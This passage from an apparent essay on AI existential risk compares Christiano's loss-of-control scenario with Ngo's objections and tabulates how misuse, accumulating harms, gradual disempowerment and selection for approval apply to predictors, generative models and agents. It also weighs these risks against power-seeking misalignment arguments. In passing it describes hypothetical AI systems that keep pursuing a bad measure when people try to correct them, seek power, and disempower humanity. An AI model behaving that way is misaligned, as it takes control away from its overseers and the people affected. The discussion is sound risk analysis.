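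It is less clear whether Christiano's whole scenario can happen without goal-directed AI. In an exchange with Richard Ngo about the post *some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic ai*, Christiano said he hadn't meant to claim that the systems were narrow or lacked agency, and confirmed that even in the slower half of his scenario they understand the world and adapt their behaviour to achieve particular goals. He compared a news feed that happens to polarise people to a toaster, which "steers" the world towards toast only in a trivial sense. A click predictor can therefore do harm without a goal, but permanent loss of control probably requires a system that keeps finding new ways to raise its score when people try to stop it.

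Ngo doubts that chasing easy measurements is always a winning strategy. For example, a company that maximises revenue growth may go bankrupt, while one that aims for sustainable growth survives. He also asks why people couldn't keep replacing bad systems with better ones. Christiano replies that they might keep failing to build better ones, especially if change is very fast. Ngo's objection about replacement is strong for a news feed, since people can notice the harm and switch to another. It is weaker for systems that control the information people would need to notice a problem.

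### What each type of system would have to do

All four arguments can apply to narrow predictors, generative models and agents, but evidence about one type doesn't establish the danger from another. The table gives the main claim to establish in each case.

| Argument | Narrow predictors | Generative models | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | They predict a harmful property well enough to guide a search | Their designs work in reality, or their advice gets people past steps they would otherwise fail | They complete steps that their users couldn't |
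| Accumulating harms | Errors or overreliance weaken institutions faster than people can repair them | Fakes reduce trust, and people don't learn to deal with them | Failures spread between systems before anyone can intervene |
| Gradual disempowerment | Many of them together can replace most human work | They replace writers, teachers and officials instead of making them more productive | They can run whole organisations more cheaply than people can |
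| Selection for approval | People use their predictions to choose what others see or do | Training rewards pleasing users more than helping them | They keep pursuing a bad measure despite attempts to correct it |

AlphaFold is a poor example for most of the arguments in the table. Its training does not reward it for pleasing users, and it replaces only a small part of human work. It is most relevant to misuse, but its predictions cover only one step of a long process.

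### Can these arguments rescue the one about misalignment?

A critic can object that these are different risks and so can't support the claim that AI agents will seek power. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish accidents and misuse from misaligned goals because they involve different mechanisms and assume different levels of capability. If someone refuted instrumental convergence, a study showing that chatbots help novices with biology would not count against the refutation.

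The remedies differ too. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop a would-be terrorist but wouldn't change an agent's goals. Even perfectly obedient agents could leave people without influence, so Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions it makes. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI to prevent a sudden takeover, and a network of regulators across sectors to watch for harms that build up gradually. Some remedies may conflict. Limiting powerful models to a few organisations makes misuse harder but could concentrate power and make everyone else easier to ignore.

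The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe from misaligned agents and an independent 3% chance from everything else, for a total of about 8%. If she becomes convinced that misaligned agents are impossible, her estimate should fall only to 3%. Concern about AI as a whole therefore doesn't depend entirely on one model of agency, although the remaining 3% needs its own evidence.

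How much concern remains also depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues use the term mainly for human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues also include a future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control. An attack with an engineered virus could kill millions without meeting either definition, if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

The risks can also make one another worse. An agent that sought power would meet less resistance in a society that had already handed its army and power stations over to AI. Carlsmith's fifth premise is that power-seeking by AI grows until humanity has permanently lost power. Evidence of gradual disempowerment would make that premise more likely, given the earlier ones, but it wouldn't be evidence that any agent seeks power.
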